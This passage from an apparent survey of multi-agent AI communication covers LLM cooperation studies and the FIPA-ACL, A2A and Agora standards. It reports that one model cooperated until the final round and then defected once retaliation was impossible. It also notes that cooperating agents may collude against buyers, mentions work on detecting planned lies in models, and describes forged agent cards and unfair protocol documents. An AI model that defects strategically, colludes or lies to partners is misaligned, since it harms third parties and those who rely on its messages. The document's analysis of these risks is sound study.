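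Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A record of cooperation from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it will cooperate in its last deal with a partner.

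### Who pays for the cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperating agents may collude at the expense of others. In their Traveller's Dilemma game, for example, full cooperation means that both sellers charge the highest price, and contracts score 0.71 because they help the sellers avoid undercutting each other. The game has no buyers, but in a real market buyers would pay the higher price without having a vote on the contract.

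Tewolde therefore wants evaluators to ask who benefits from cooperation and who bears its costs. The post also proposes a "mechanism card" for each design, similar to the documents that companies publish about their models. The card would state what the mechanism requires, what it guarantees in theory, how the tested version performed and what safety failures the testers observed.

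## Message standards written by engineers

CoopEval's agents could sign contracts because one program carried every message and applied the same rules to all of them. Agents from different companies share no such program. Engineers have tried to make up for this by writing message conventions in advance, and they began long before language models existed.

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US military research programme around 1990. Each message has content and a label for what the sender is doing. One agent might send another a "tell" message with the content "raining". But research groups interpreted the labels differently, so KQML split into dialects and agents from different groups could not understand each other.

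The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Geneva association of companies and universities, hoped to prevent such dialects by defining the labels in formal logic. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defined 22 types of message for FIPA's language, FIPA-ACL. Agents did not have to support them all, but any agent that used one had to follow its definition.

### FIPA's "inform" message

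The basic type is "inform", with which a sender i gives a receiver j some statement φ, such as "it is raining". The definition has a condition that must hold before the agent sends the message, and an effect that the sender intends:

Condition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means the sender believes the statement. The rest of the condition means the sender does not think the receiver already has a view on it, either a firm belief (Bif) or a leaning one way or the other (Uif). The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe the statement too.

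A sender reporting that it is raining should use "confirm" if it thinks the receiver already suspects rain. If it thinks the receiver expects a dry day, it should send "disconfirm" with the content "it is dry". The right label therefore depends on what the sender thinks the receiver believes, although the sender doesn't have to find out whether it is right.

An agent that receives "inform" may conclude that the sender believes the statement and wants it to be believed. According to FIPA, whether the receiver should also believe it depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. In a footnote to the definition of "confirm", FIPA acknowledges that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and places such cases outside the specification. FIPA-ACL therefore gives messages a shared meaning but assumes that senders are honest, which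 the announcement games give reason to doubt.

FIPA built several other message types out of "inform". An agent that sends "agree" informs its partner that it intends to do what the partner requested. An agreement in FIPA-ACL therefore reports the sender's present intention, and a later change of intention does not make the report false.

### Nobody can see what a program believes

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) asked how to verify that a program follows such definitions. Checking a message's form is trivial, but checking the condition on "inform" requires finding out whether the program believes what it sends, and nobody knew how to attribute beliefs in FIPA's sense to an arbitrary program.

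The computer scientist Munindar Singh had raised the same objection a year earlier. He argued that a standard is useless if nobody can determine which agent failed to comply when an exchange breaks down. Most programs have no list named "beliefs" in memory to inspect, so the designer can claim the program believes whatever is convenient. Two programs with identical lists may also behave differently.

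Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with knowledge, defined in terms of a program's states. A program knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation that the program can't tell apart from its present one. For example, a weather program might send "it is raining" only after its sensor detects water. If only rain can wet the sensor, the program knows that it is raining whenever it reaches the line of code that sends the message. If a garden sprinkler can also wet the sensor, the program is in the same state whether the water came from rain or the sprinkler, so it does not know that it is raining and should not send the message.

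This lets an engineer prove that the condition holds, but it requires a model of the programs involved. It is also stricter than FIPA's rule because it requires knowledge instead of sincere belief. In this logic an agent can know only what is true, so an honest mistake breaks the rule. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept. Applying the method to a language model would mean proving things about billions of numbers. Even the statistical alternatives are uncertain, as shown by the attempt by Tirapongprasert and colleagues to read planned lies from a model's internal state.

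### The same exchange, defined by commitments

Singh proposed defining messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. Someone who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the price, whatever they privately intended. Similarly, a market for agents could attach commitments to roles. A seller might have to answer requests for quotes and honour a quote for a fixed period. A public rule can even substitute for sincerity, such as a rule that a seller must quote every customer the same price during that period.

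Suppose a buyer's agent requests 50 boxes of plums by Friday and the seller's agent replies "agree". The two approaches interpret what follows differently:

| Event | Defined by beliefs and intentions | Defined by commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday: the buyer sends "request"** | The buyer wants the seller to deliver | The seller owes nothing yet |
| **Monday: the seller sends "agree"** | The seller believes that it intends to deliver | The seller owes the buyer 50 boxes by Friday |
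| **Wednesday: the seller sells the plums to somebody else** | The seller may have changed its mind, which doesn't make Monday's message false | The seller still owes 50 boxes |
| **Friday: no plums arrive** | The seller broke the standard only if it had no intention of delivering on Monday | The seller has broken its commitment |

A standard based on commitments lets anyone who has the messages and the delivery record settle the dispute, whereas one based on beliefs and intentions would require the buyer to prove what the seller believed or intended on Monday. Shi and colleagues could separate planned lies from changes of mind only because they had the agents write down their private plans, which no real seller would hand over.

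FIPA's conditions also rule out some useful messages. If two agents have agreed on a price of $5, one of them may want to close the deal by repeating "so the price is $5". It can't use "inform" for this, because it thinks the other agent already believes the price is $5. Under a commitment-based definition, the repetition could be what makes the price binding.

Commitments work less well for statements of fact. If "it is raining" commits the sender to the truth of the statement, an honest agent whose faulty sensor wrongly detects rain breaks that commitment, so a market's designers have to decide which mistakes to excuse. Like CoopEval's contracts, commitments also need somebody to enforce them.

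### Agent2Agent

The best-known current standard is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025.

A2A passed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, in June 2025. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that has overseen A2A since August 2026. The first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026.

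An agent that offers services through A2A publishes an "agent card", a small file at a fixed place on its owner's website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists what a card must contain:

| Field | What a software-testing agent might enter |
|---|---|
| **Name, description and version** | "TestBot", "Tests web applications", 2.1 |
| **Interfaces** | The address to contact and the technical format to use |
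| **Capabilities** | Whether it can send live progress updates |
| **Default inputs and outputs** | Accepts text and code files, returns text |
| **Skills** | "Run regression tests", with a description and search tags |

The provider's name, login requirements and signatures are optional.

In the A2A project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client agent sends a message made of parts, which can be text, files or structured data. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task and gives it an ID. The client can check the task's status, follow it live or request its cancellation, until the task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The remote agent delivers its results as "artifacts", such as a document or a piece of code.

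A2A standardises much less of a message's meaning than FIPA did. Each message records whether it comes from the client's side or the remote agent's, but A2A has no counterpart to FIPA's "inform" or "agree", so the agents have to work out from the wording whether a message is a guess, a report or a promise. Language models can do this far better than the programs of 2002 could, but they can still misread each other. A task marked "completed" is as ambiguous as software reported as "done", and the agent that did the work also reports its status.

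Agents that use A2A also don't have to reveal their plans, memory or tools. This protects trade secrets and lets very different systems work together, but it rules out checking a partner in Wooldridge's way or reading its code as CliqueBot does.

### What a signature on a card proves

A client reads an agent's card before it has any reason to trust what the card says. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for developers, explains that a digital signature guards against an attacker altering or replacing the card, which could redirect the client to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent doesn't have.

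To sign a card, the owner first puts it into a standard form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that copies with the same content are identical character by character. Software then computes a signature from that text and the owner's secret key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a version in which the signature includes the location of the public key. If a client accepted any key it found this way, an attacker could fool it by signing a false card and giving the location of their own key. The client therefore needs a policy on whose keys to accept and what to do when an owner withdraws one, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) notes.

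A valid signature from a trusted key shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that TestBot can test software, because the owner of a useless agent can sign an exaggerated description as easily as an accurate one. Signing every card therefore wouldn't remove the market for lemons that threatens capability advertisements. A signature makes it harder for the owner to deny having made a claim, which helps a client that wants to complain, sue or warn others. But if owners can easily get new keys that clients accept, they can still abandon an identity that has a bad reputation.

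| What the client wants to know | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| **Has anyone altered the card?** | A valid signature |
| **Who issued it?** | A valid signature and a trusted record of whose key it is |
| **Can the agent do the work?** | Independent tests or a record of past results |
| **Will it do the work honestly?** | A deposit, an enforceable contract or a reputation worth keeping |

Signing an agent card and checking the signature are both optional. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference describes a trimmed card with no signature field. The Linux Foundation has taken on a separate project, Agent Name Service, to provide verifiable identities for agents.

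Identity is also a problem on the client's side. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), an engineer at the cloud company Eon describes moving three specialist agents behind A2A. The team found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking. An agent with access to salary data, for example, needs to distinguish the head of finance from an intern. The protocol also did not carry enough information about an answer's sources for a second person to check it. The team would still choose A2A. Developers can add the missing information through extensions, but these help only if both sides support them. Incompatible extensions could also recreate KQML's problem with dialects.

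### Support and use

*A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own announcement, reports backing from more than 150 organisations, support in the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and live use in supply chains and finance. Independent accounts from the same autumn report limited use. *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (2026), by the developer Marc Dougherty, recommends A2A but says that few people use it and that even advanced teams of agents still mostly run on a single machine. In November, Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

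These accounts are compatible, because a company can back a standard or build it into a product without its agents dealing with unfamiliar agents. Agents that share a machine usually also share an owner, so they have less need for cards and signatures. A2A has therefore had little testing in the situation it was designed for, where agents with different owners interact for the first time.

### Agora: agents write the standard themselves

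Samuele Marro and colleagues introduced the Agora protocol in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). They start from a trilemma. It is hard for one way of communicating to handle many kinds of message, run efficiently, and be easy to adopt without much human work. Plain English can express many kinds of message and needs little setup, but a language model has to process every message. A fixed format takes little computation, but people have to program each agent to use it, and it covers only what its designers foresaw.

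Agora's agents start in natural language and switch to a fixed format for exchanges they repeat often. Suppose a restaurant's agent asks a supplier's agent for plum prices every morning. The two can negotiate a "protocol document", a text that lists and defines the fields in each request and reply. Each agent then writes an ordinary program that follows the document, so the daily exchange no longer needs a language model. If the restaurant's agent asks whether the plums suit a particular dessert, the two go back to natural language.

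In Agora, every message that relies on a protocol document includes an identifier computed from the document's text. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) explains that this lets agents store and reuse documents. Changing a word would change the identifier, so both sides can check that they have the same version. They can still interpret it differently, just as the Hanabi programs that knew a convention often failed to apply it correctly. But people can also read the document, unlike the codes that GlossoGen's teams developed without anyone designing them.

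Negotiation saves money only when the exchange is repeated. If an exchange in English costs 1 cent, agreeing on a document and writing the programs costs 40 cents, and later exchanges cost almost nothing, two agents need about 40 exchanges to break even. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cut costs to a fifth of what they would have been with natural language alone. This is good evidence of savings in a network with many repeated requests, but it doesn't show how well negotiation works between agents with opposed interests.

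Such agents might disagree about the document itself. A supplier with bruised plums would prefer a format with no field for quality, and a weaker model might accept it without noticing the omission. Agents can also reuse documents written by strangers. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) points out that Agora has no central authority that approves documents. The code proves that the text is unchanged, but an agent still has to judge whether the terms are fair and whether a program built from them is safe to run.

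### Where each kind of standard struggles

| | FIPA-ACL | A2A | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in advance** | Message types and what senders must believe | Cards, messages and stages of a task | A minimal message format |
| **Left to the agents** | The subject matter | What the content means | Almost everything, including new formats |
| **What outsiders can check** | The form of a message | The form, and who signed a card | Whether messages fit the cited document |
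| **Main difficulty** | Senders that are not sincere | Disputes over what was promised or completed | Brief encounters and unequal bargaining |

A fixed standard lets agents that have never interacted start working together at once, but it is awkward to change. In July 2025, A2A's developers renamed the file that holds the agent card, so a client that knew only the old name would no longer find the cards of agents that had switched. Two Agora agents can change their format whenever they both agree to, but an auditor may then have to check hundreds of private documents instead of one standard.

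The two approaches can also work together, because Agora doesn't depend on a particular way of delivering messages. Two agents could use A2A to exchange a protocol document that defines "completed" as meaning the software has passed a named set of tests. The document could also require the seller to refund the price if the software hasn't passed. The buyer would still need to run the tests itself or have someone it trusts run them.
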